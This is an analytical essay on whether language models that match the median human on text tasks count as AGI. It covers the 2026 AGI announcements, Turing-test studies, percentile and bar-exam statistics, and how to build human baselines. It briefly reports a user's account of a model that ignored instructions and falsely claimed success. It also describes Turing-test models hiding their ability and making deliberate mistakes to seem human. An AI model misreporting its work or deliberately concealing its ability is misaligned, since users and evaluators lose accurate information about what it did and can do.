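# Does matching the median human on text tasks count as AGI? Percentile benchmarks and the uneven abilities of language models

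## The claim that AGI is already here, and the three premises it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities at about human level. Researchers disagree about how broad those abilities must be and which humans to compare them with. For most of its history, the term referred to something in the future. In 2026, several prominent people announced that AGI had arrived, referring to language models. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict the next word in a text. With further training, it can answer questions, hold conversations, and write reports and computer programs. Here, "language model" also includes the chat and agent products that companies build on such models.

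The most widely reported announcement came with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words quoted in that headline, and that he personally believes the company has reached AGI. But he hedged, telling reporters "I think we're there" while leaving it "up to the reader to decide" (*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, The Next Web, 2026). In an interview recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Stratechery).

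OpenAI as a company was even more careful. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that its launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI. OpenAI did publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, in a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the Nvidia chips on which it had trained Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier declarations by Huang, the latest on a podcast in March, where he took AGI to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company. In his September post, Huang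 did not mention that test. According to Fox Business, he and Nvidia have also used a quite different test, which is top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardized tests across a range of fields.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, because Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes the investment but adds that it does not make Huang's claim false. The missing definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check the claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified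 a definition, a test or a threshold.

### "Minimum viable AGI"

A claim with criteria attached had appeared in late February on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who worry about the risks of AI. The author of *AGI is Here*, who refers to himself in the comments as Gordon, asked what he would have expected of an AGI back in 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2. He came up with four abilities:

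- thinking, including novel reasoning;
- planning, including plans for things nobody has done before;
- achieving goals, including intermediate goals that the system sets for itself;
- enough flexibility to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do.

Gordon thought it hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both then about two weeks old, had the first three. He granted that the fourth was open to debate, since he can make a peanut butter sandwich and the models cannot. But he attributed this to their harnesses, the software that gives models tools, memory and instructions. A harness can greatly affect performance. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. Gordon was confident that, with a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics, the existing models could make the sandwich, if at absurd expense.

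Gordon called this "minimum viable AGI", meaning a system just general enough to make the label reasonable. He conceded that it falls short of what people usually picture, which is a system that has solved continual learning, perceives through every sense and has a robot body. The fourth criterion is also milder than it looks, because it requires a system to attempt most human tasks but doesn't specify how well. When readers complained about the lack of supporting examples, Gordon replied that he was not trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI. He wrote the post mostly because he was "freaking out about the state of things".

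One of his readers had called AGI "a cloud of things" and the debate over its arrival a waste of time. Another replied that the definition is clear, and that an AGI is a program that can do any task a human can do by operating a computer. To make this testable, the commenter suggested adding a percentile, so that the system must do better than 50 percent of the human participants on every task that anyone manages to define.

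A score at the 90th percentile is higher than 90 percent of the scores in a group, and the 50th percentile is the median, or middle score. The commenter believed that people who talk about AGI already have some percentile in mind, but leave it unstated because of "the can of sociological worms it opens". Under this proposal, a system either is AGI or is not. If it fails at any computer task a typical person can do, it is narrow AI, however well it does on other tasks.

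People who replied doubted that a sharp definition would stay sharp. One reader wrote that many definitions are in circulation and that most people who use the word have picked up its meaning from context without adopting any of them. Even if everyone agreed on the 50 percent test, someone would build a system that failed a few tasks nobody much cared about, and people would be tempted to call it AGI for most purposes. The response was that AGI has meaning only by contrast with narrow AI, so it cannot have exceptions. On this view, a system that does three important things well is a good narrow system. Another participant compared the question to asking the way to one's house, which makes sense from across the city but not from the front yard.

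In this exchange, the proposer of the 50 percent test wanted a stricter definition than Gordon's, and the words "every task" make it stricter. Someone who holds that AGI is here because models outdo the typical person on most text work uses the same percentile but reaches the opposite conclusion. Another commenter proposed that an AGI should be able to do most fully remote jobs that an average human could learn and that require only email or text messages. This definition is limited to text and uses an ordinary person as the standard, yet the commenter evidently thought that the models of February 2026 failed it.

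### Where the term came from

The use of percentiles to define AGI came after the term itself. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's first use to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud had in mind systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. As quoted in METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, they would be usable in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He compared these systems with the human brain but did not specify whose.

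In 2001 Shane Legg, later a founder of Google DeepMind, coined the same term without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which came out in 2007. In the book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues report it, an AGI has reasonable self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it "didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition emphasizes breadth and learning, and it doesn't compare AGI with people. Goertzel still sees it that way, and told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

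Later definitions returned to comparing AI systems with humans. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes an AGI as a highly autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", again without specifying which humans. Proposals such as Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023) introduced explicit percentiles, grading systems against skilled adults.

### The argument in three premises

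One argument that AGI is already here is that language models do most text tasks at least as well as a typical person. A text task is one that can be set and answered in writing.

1. Text tasks are the domain that matters for deciding whether a system is an AGI.
2. Language models match or beat the median human across text tasks.
3. A system that matches or beats the median human across the domain that matters is an AGI.

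Conclusion: language models are AGI, so AGI is already here.

None of Brockman, Huang and Gordon argued in exactly this way. The three premises are a reconstruction of what a person has to believe to get from the comparison with a typical human to the announcement that AGI is here. If all three are true, the conclusion follows, provided that "median human" and "across" mean the same thing each time. Their meanings can easily shift. For example, someone might show that models beat the median person on average over a thousand tasks, then use a definition that requires an AGI to beat the median person on each task. Premises 2 and 3 would then be true in different senses of "across", so the conclusion wouldn't follow.

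Some people in the industry defend Premise 1. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the question of how far text models can go is settled: "it is going to go to AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, supported the premise by telling Musser that predicting the next word of a text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is therefore an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it would lead a system to a much wider range of abilities.

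To refute the premise, a critic would have to name an ability that is part of general intelligence but that written questions and answers cannot reveal. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, suggested some in November 2026, when Elon Musk had moved on from AGI and posted that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports LeCun's answer that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Musser instead points out that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, so language is separable from the rest of intelligence, at least in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models.

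Brockman told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, and other reporters that the "AGI era" could be said to start with computer use, meaning a model's ability to work a computer as a person does. That includes looking at a screen and moving a pointer, so his case rests on more than reading and writing text.

Measurement can settle premise 2, at least in principle. Evidence against it would be text tasks on which the median member of a stated group outperforms the best models under the same conditions. One such task is enough to refute the premise if "across" means that models must at least match the median on every task, but a claim about average performance could still be true despite dozens of them.

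Evidence for the premise can also turn out to be worthless, most often because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training text includes the test questions or their answers. A high score may then reflect memory, so Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to use private tests.

Reports of failure need the same care. One reader of *AGI is Here* tried to get a model to extract sections from books and reformat them, which is surely a text task, but found that it ignored numbered instructions and claimed success after every prompt. Others replied that this sort of job works well for them, and recommended a different harness and a different company's model. Both reports may be accurate, and the anecdotes alone don't show whether the model, the harness or the instructions were at fault.

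The claim also depends on how much help a system may have. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had used GPT-5.6 to transfer his music playlists from iTunes to Spotify. The model finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Whether that counts as matching a person depends on whether the standard is only the finished product or also requires doing the job unsupervised.

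Premise 3 is a claim about what deserves the name AGI, so no experiment can settle it. A critic can attack it by describing a system that satisfies it but lacks something people mean by general intelligence, such as the ability to learn new kinds of problems, which Legg and Goertzel had in mind. A critic can also point out that many definitions in use set the level higher. Roytburg cites a well-known one that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. METR uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, autumn 2026), Ethan Mollick used most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer as the standard, and judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" there.

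Agüera y Arcas rejects the premise and treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig announced on that basis in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Their claim doesn't depend on a comparison with the median human, so showing that premise 2 is false would not undermine it.

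## What counts as a text task

Whether text tasks are the domain that matters (premise 1) depends on how broadly "text" is defined. The narrow definition covers work on a supplied passage: summarizing, editing, translating or classifying it, or answering questions about it. The broad definition covers anything a person could do by writing, including research, legal advice and managing a project by email. Computer work is broader still and includes everything people do through a screen and keyboard.

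When a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit, the text tasks on the narrow reading are summarizing the lease and checking whether it mentions cleaning. The wide reading also includes working out whether the law supports her, writing to the landlord, answering his excuses for several weeks and deciding when to settle. Computer work adds searching her photos for the one that shows a clean oven, finding the right form on the court's website and filing it.

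If text tasks are only the narrow ones, premise 1 is hard to accept, because a system could do them well while relying on someone else to decide which passages matter. If they also include broader tasks, such as winning the dispute with the landlord, the premise is plausible, because winning takes legal knowledge, planning and some sense of what the landlord wants. Computer work is an even better domain for general intelligence, but anyone who relies on it, as Brockman did, replaces premise 1 with a different premise.

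Premise 2, that models match the median human, gets harder to establish as the domain grows. Models already did this on narrow tasks before ChatGPT existed. GLUE and SuperGLUE, collections of nine and eight language tasks, test skills such as paraphrase, grammar and reading comprehension, and *Beyond rating scales* counted 20 models above the human score by September 2022. Few people called those models AGI. An argument fails if it supports premise 2 with evidence from a narrow domain but relies on a wide one to make premise 1 appealing.

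### Why Turing chose typing

The idea of testing intelligence in writing goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a human from a machine.

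The players in Turing's game type so that their voices don't give them away. Typing also draws what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalize a machine for failing in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. He thought questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, where follow-up questions can reveal whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion".

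Turing's choice of text is an argument for reading "text task" broadly. He wanted a channel that would hide the body but allow conversation on almost any subject, and summarizing a supplied passage would not have served that purpose.

A typed exchange leaves out physical skill and speech. Turing allowed witnesses to brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a witness can explain how to splint a broken wrist without having to splint one. Removing the voice may also make machines harder to detect. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges correctly classified about 84 percent of the conversations between a person and a machine. Judges in typed tests have done much worse, but the systems and test designs also differ, so sound alone may not explain the gap.

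### The Jones and Bergen experiment

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran the best-known Turing tests of language models. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported two studies with five-minute conversations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a third study with fifteen-minute conversations.

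The participants in the five-minute studies were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and could send messages of up to 300 characters. At the end, the interrogator judged which witness was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

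Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news and some facts that the participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

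| System | Overall | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A system passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, which means its win rate is not significantly below 50 percent. Both models passed with the persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, both models failed with the undergraduates, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

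Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so in the third study 205 Prolific workers talked for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and Llama won 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for ELIZA. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in a three-party test held in Finnish with 66 registered participants.

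Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion for passing. Against GPT-4.5 without the persona, interrogators were right in 64 percent of games, so the model met the forecast but failed the test.

The Turing test doesn't measure competence very well. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without teaching it any law, arithmetic or French. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so to do well, a model has to hide some of its ability. Turing foresaw this and expected a machine to make deliberate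 mistakes in arithmetic.

Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. They deny that simple tricks explain the result, because the machine competes against a real person in every game, and a machine that wins most of its games has seemed more human than most of those people. This is a fair reply to the charge that the models only fooled gullible judges, but it gives premise 2 little support, because seeming more human than the typical participant is one task and the premise concerns all the others. *AI and its consequences for the written word* makes the related point that inferring intelligence from well-formulated text is not logically valid, though the conclusion may be true.

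The experiment does support the smaller claim that the models could keep up a conversation on whatever came up. The interrogators made up their questions as they went, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the limits: the judges were strangers, the exchanges lasted minutes, and longer tests are almost absent from the literature. The tenant's letters to her landlord would continue for much longer than those exchanges.

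### Four hard cases

Counting the letters in a word is a text task on any reading. For years, models were known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that software first cuts the text into tokens (common chunks of characters) and gives the model a number for each one. The model never receives the word as a row of letters. Some people conclude that letter counting is an unfair test, a bit like asking a person about the ultraviolet markings on a flower, which people can't see.

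*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows that splitting a word into tokens need not destroy information about its letters, because the number of times a letter appears in the word is the sum of its counts in the tokens. To count the r's in "strawberry" from the tokens "straw" and "berry", a model needs only to have learned that the first contains one r and the second two. Because the vocabulary of tokens is finite, a model could in principle store every such count.

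Researchers disagree about how much the tokens matter in practice. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked eight fairly small, openly available models how many characters various words contain. Without step-by-step reasoning or worked examples, the models were 97.7 percent accurate on English words that formed a single token and 46.2 percent accurate on those with six or more. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) separated the two factors for 2,007 words in a related spelling task and found that length accounted for most of the decline in performance.

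Leading models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from November 2025 in which leading chatbots answered that question correctly but failed on variants, such as a misspelling with an extra r. These are a few hand-picked failures by models that companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Still, dropping letter counting from the domain because models are bad at it makes premise 2 true by definition. It is better to keep it and argue about how much weight it deserves.

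Larni and colleagues also set a harder task: copying the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words. The best model scored 6.75 percent. Most people would dislike this task too, but a short computer program can do it instantly. The result of any comparison therefore depends on whether the model may write and run a program and whether the person may use a pencil or a computer.

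Some puzzles show colored squares on a grid and ask for the rule that turns one pattern into another. These puzzles formally count as text tasks because anyone can write the grid as rows of digits, one digit per color. Turing's chess question also counts because he gave the position of three pieces in notation and asked for a move, though most people would want to see the board.

A text task is better defined as one that people ordinarily do in writing than as one that could be written down, since nearly any puzzle with a finite description could be. This definition includes letter counting but excludes colored-grid puzzles. An evaluator who includes the grid puzzles anyway should specify the format given to people and to models, because a person who sees colors and a model that receives digits are solving different problems. A person given only the digits would probably do much worse.

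The tenant's dispute lasts months, and every letter in it is text, but the fifteenth makes sense only to someone who remembers the other fourteen. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on every part of long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information. Developers get around this with the harness, which can save the letters and put them back in front of the model each time.

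For a single dispute, that works if the letters contain everything that matters. It works less well when a human correspondent would learn things without writing them down, such as the fact that this landlord gives way only when someone names a date. The correspondence is still a text task on the wide reading, and excluding it because it needs memory would shrink the domain back toward the narrow one. How reliably models manage long tasks is a separate, empirical question.

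A manager asks an employee to email a client that a delivery will be late. To write the email well, the employee has to know that the client's director was promised the date in person and that a colleague already apologized last week. The output is text, but most of the input has never been written down, so the task doesn't meet the definition as it stands.

Jones and Bergen found a mild version of this. Undergraduates spotted the machines more often than Prolific workers did, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about the latest slang or lunch spots on campus. The researchers had already put local facts into the prompt, and GPT-4.5 still beat the real students most of the time. So someone can write down part of what insiders know and give it to the model, but whoever selects those facts has done part of the job. An evaluator who supplies a tidy briefing with each task has turned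 workplace tasks into text tasks before the test begins. This matters when interpreting studies that report that models match professionals on office work.

### Should the domain stop at text?

One argument for a text-only domain is that much paid work consists of reading and writing, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Jones and Bergen think models that can pass as people could take over parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. But reading and writing are seldom the whole of a job, as the late delivery shows. Economic value is also a strange measure of generality, since a machine that could only lay bricks would be very valuable.

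Another argument is that intelligence doesn't require a working body. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four UC San Diego academics who argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived cite Stephen Hawking as an example. He communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Turing used the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that a machine could learn without eyes or legs as long as teacher and pupil could communicate.

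The examples of Hawking and Keller show that intelligence survives the loss of movement or of some senses, but they leave open whether it can exist with text alone. Hawking could see and hear, and had walked and spoken normally as a young man. Keller learned words through touch. A defender can answer that premise 1 concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it.

Critics of the text-only domain point to the range of human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad human abilities, which he compiled from research. Seven concern the senses or movement, including touch, hearing and physical coordination. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the "well-educated adult" standard, draws on the same research tradition and tests working memory with sounds and images as well as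 text.

Testing only text changes the result. In the breakdown in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, GPT-5 scored 100 percent on working memory for text, 25 percent for images and zero for sound. An evaluator who tested only text would have reported perfect working memory and missed the weaknesses with images and sound. Newer models may well do better.

Defenders can reply that McGrew's list describes how people differ, not what intelligence consists of. A person who loses the sense of smell has lost an ability on the list but is just as intelligent as before. Defenders may also suspect critics of raising the standard as machines improve. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people downgrade each ability once machines acquire it. That suspicion is unfair here, because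 psychologists listed touch and hearing among human abilities long before any chatbot passed a Turing test.

The two sides disagree most clearly about physical skill. Some researchers propose an "embodied Turing test", which *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes as a challenge to handle the physical world as skillfully as a living counterpart does. Turing would have classed that as a physical ability, like racing an airplane, rather than an intellectual one. He is right to exclude it if "general" means as broad as the human intellect, but if the word covers everything a human being can do, text tasks are not enough. People use the word both ways, and we can't settle which meaning to use by studying models.

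The objection about learning on the job is more serious because it doesn't depend on having a body. A new employee who writes poor emails in the first week writes better ones by the third month, having learned who wants detail and who wants one line. A defender could reply that this ability isn't essential to intelligence, since people with severe amnesia lose much of it and can still reason and converse. That may be true, but they also struggle to hold the kind of job that the economic argument relies on. The long correspondence and the workplace email both require this kind of learning, so a critic who stops requiring perception and physical skill can still raise the objection under the wide reading of text.

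## Who the median human is, and how human performance is measured

Premise 2, that language models match or beat the median human, depends on which humans count as well as on which tasks. People who compare models with "humans" can have several groups in mind:

- all adults;
- adults with a certain amount of schooling;
- people who have the skill the task calls for;
- people who do the task for a living;
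- whoever happened to take the test.

The choice of comparison group can decide the result. Fewer than one person in a thousand speaks Finnish, so the median adult could not produce a usable translation of a page of it. A program that got one sentence in twenty right would beat that median. The median person who reads Finnish would produce a decent translation, and the median professional translator would produce one that a client would pay for. The same program could be far below both of those medians.

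Drafting a contract is similar, because most adults have never done it and don't know how. Most don't know how to write a computer program or a patent application either. Someone who wants premise 2 to be true can therefore compare models with all adults and fill the list with specialist tasks. Models would do better in nearly every comparison, but mostly because few people ever learn to do any one of these tasks.

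The median adult is a more demanding standard on tasks that nearly everyone does. Many people have written a letter of complaint, so a model that writes a better one than the median adult has outperformed someone with a little practice. Surveys of adult literacy give some idea of how skilled that person is.

A defender of the claim could reply that the median adult's zero in Finnish is a real limit on human generality. A model that can passably translate Finnish, draft contracts and fix programs does have a breadth that no human has. But this argument rests entirely on breadth, and the comparison with the median adult adds nothing to it, since any score above zero would be enough.

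Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI avoids the problem by comparing models with skilled adults, and one of its levels is set at their 50th percentile. But the group of skilled adults changes with the task, from Finnish speakers to contract lawyers to programmers. No one reaches the median of all these groups, so a system that did would be more broadly skilled than any person has ever been. Someone may reasonably want to reserve "AGI" for such a system, but it would be inaccurate to describe that system as matching a typical person.

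### A percentile is a rank

A percentile is the share of people in a sample who scored lower, so it depends on who is in the sample and how closely their scores bunch together. It doesn't measure how much better one performance is than another.

Percentiles can make differences in knowledge look larger than they are when human scores are close together. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) reports how two OpenAI models did on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 answered 51 percent of the questions correctly, which put it at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees. Its successor, GPT-4, answered 78 percent correctly, which put it at the 97th percentile. The models were so far apart in rank because almost all the trainees scored within the 27 percentage points between them.

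When many people get the maximum score, percentiles instead understate performance. GPT-4 earned the top grade on AP Biology, an exam for American high school students, but OpenAI plotted this result at the 85th percentile, the highest rank possible on that exam, because 15 percent of test-takers earn the same grade.

The median is also a percentile, so it has the same weakness. When people's scores are close together, a few more correct answers can move a system from below the median to above it. Premise 2 would then become true for that task even though the system had barely improved.

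### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known percentile for a language model is GPT-4's bar exam result, which OpenAI published when it released the model in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's score as 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of test takers. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models.

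The organization that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the one it reported for GPT-4. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the closest match was a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 fell at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. Repeaters score much lower than first-timers, so a given score ranks higher in February than in July. On the latest July chart available, GPT-4's score fell at about the 68th percentile.

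The July candidates also include repeaters, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time. He assumed their scores follow a bell curve, took the average (287.6) from official data and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. By this estimate, about 62 percent of first-timers score below GPT-4's 298.

To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, he then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. His figures put 31 percent of first-timers below that mark, which leaves 69 out of every 100. Of those 69, 31 score between 270 and GPT-4's 298 (62 minus 31). Dividing 31 by 69 gives 45 percent, so GPT-4 ranked at the 45th percentile of those who passed. (The abstract of the article gives 48, but the results section gives 45.)

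Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. Martínez also ranked GPT-4 on each half separately.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. On the whole exam, it beat the median candidate but not the median person who passed. On the essays, it beat only the February group's median.

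The essay scores are also the least reliable part of the table. The researchers who ran the simulated exam graded the essays themselves, by comparing them with good answers published by the Maryland bar examiners. They didn't report using a formal rubric or having any training in bar exam grading. The multiple-choice result is better supported, because when Martínez repeated that part, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right, compared with 75.7 percent in the original test.

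He also varied the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the questions right when he simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5 percent when he used a detailed prompt with sample questions and explained answers. Changing the prompt therefore moved GPT-4 from just below the median new lawyer, at the 48th percentile of people who passed the exam, to the 82nd percentile.

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez telling a legal education course that first-time candidates are probably the best comparison group. To compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, he would use those who passed. Nearly everyone in both groups has studied law, so neither resembles people in general. The median adult would do terribly on the essays, so even GPT-4's 15th percentile among new lawyers is far above the median human if "human" covers all adults. GPT-4 could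 therefore have written worse legal essays than most new lawyers but better ones than nearly everybody alive.

### What a sound human baseline needs

Exam boards test thousands of people under supervision, but the creators of most benchmarks must collect a human baseline themselves, and many have done it badly. Cowley, Natter and colleagues observed in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that machine learning researchers had no agreed method for measuring human performance. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined the baselines behind some early claims that models had surpassed people at understanding language.

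For several tasks, the SuperGLUE benchmark measured human performance by hiring online workers and keeping only those who scored at or above the median in a trial. Five of these workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human one. A model could therefore score below the human score on the leaderboard and still beat the median worker.

Other faults made people look worse than they are. On one reading task, workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to read carefully. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the models' lead there. They also found errors in the answer keys. A model can learn the patterns in these errors from its training examples, while a person who answers sensibly loses a point.

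The samples of questions that people answered were often tiny. On SuperGLUE's set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3 percent of the test the models took. The people scored 89.0 percent and the best model 92.4. If those 100 questions were a random sample, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than the model's 3.4-point lead.

The number of people tested also matters. If an evaluator tests ten people picked at random, there is about a 98 percent chance that the population's median score lies between their second-lowest and second-highest scores. That range may stretch from someone who barely understood the task to someone who is very good at it. A study of this size can show that a system is far above the median, but not that it is slightly above.

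Declerck and colleagues thought the evidence was too poor to show whether models had overtaken people. They recommended that benchmark creators train people properly, pay them more and publish each person's answers. Anyone could then compute the median, which a majority vote doesn't show.

On some tasks, the official answer may be no better than the human one. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral judgment and social situations, and showed them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7 percent of the time. On a task about recognizing supportive remarks, agreement was 45 percent, worse than guessing. Participants gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100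 for supportiveness, but the official answer is "unsupportive".

A model that scored 90 percent on such a test would beat the median participant by a wide margin, but this would show only that the model agrees with whoever wrote the answer key more often than ordinary people do. Ying and colleagues chose subjective tasks on purpose, so their figure doesn't apply to arithmetic or law. For subjective tasks, they recommend comparing a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers.

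Finally, people and models should be tested under the same conditions, which is hard to arrange. Martínez argues that a model trained on a vast amount of text effectively takes the bar exam with the books open, even though GPT-4, like the human candidates, had no books to consult. One can answer that lawyers also remember what they have read, though none of them has read as much. The comparison is fair as a measure of what the system can do, since its memory is part of the system, but it overstates how well the system reasons.

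Since no baseline will be perfect, evaluators should at least describe theirs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, how they were recruited, their qualifications, the resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Evaluators with no human baseline have to explain why. If OpenAI had given these details for the bar exam, Martínez wouldn't have had to guess which candidates GPT-4 had beaten.

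### Google DeepMind's protocol

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a three-stage method for comparing an AI system with people across all of cognition. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

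1. The evaluator tests the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, and an independent party checks both them and the results. They vary in format and difficulty, and include some that people find easy and AI systems find hard.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.
3. For each faculty, the evaluator calculates what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentiles make up the system's cognitive profile.

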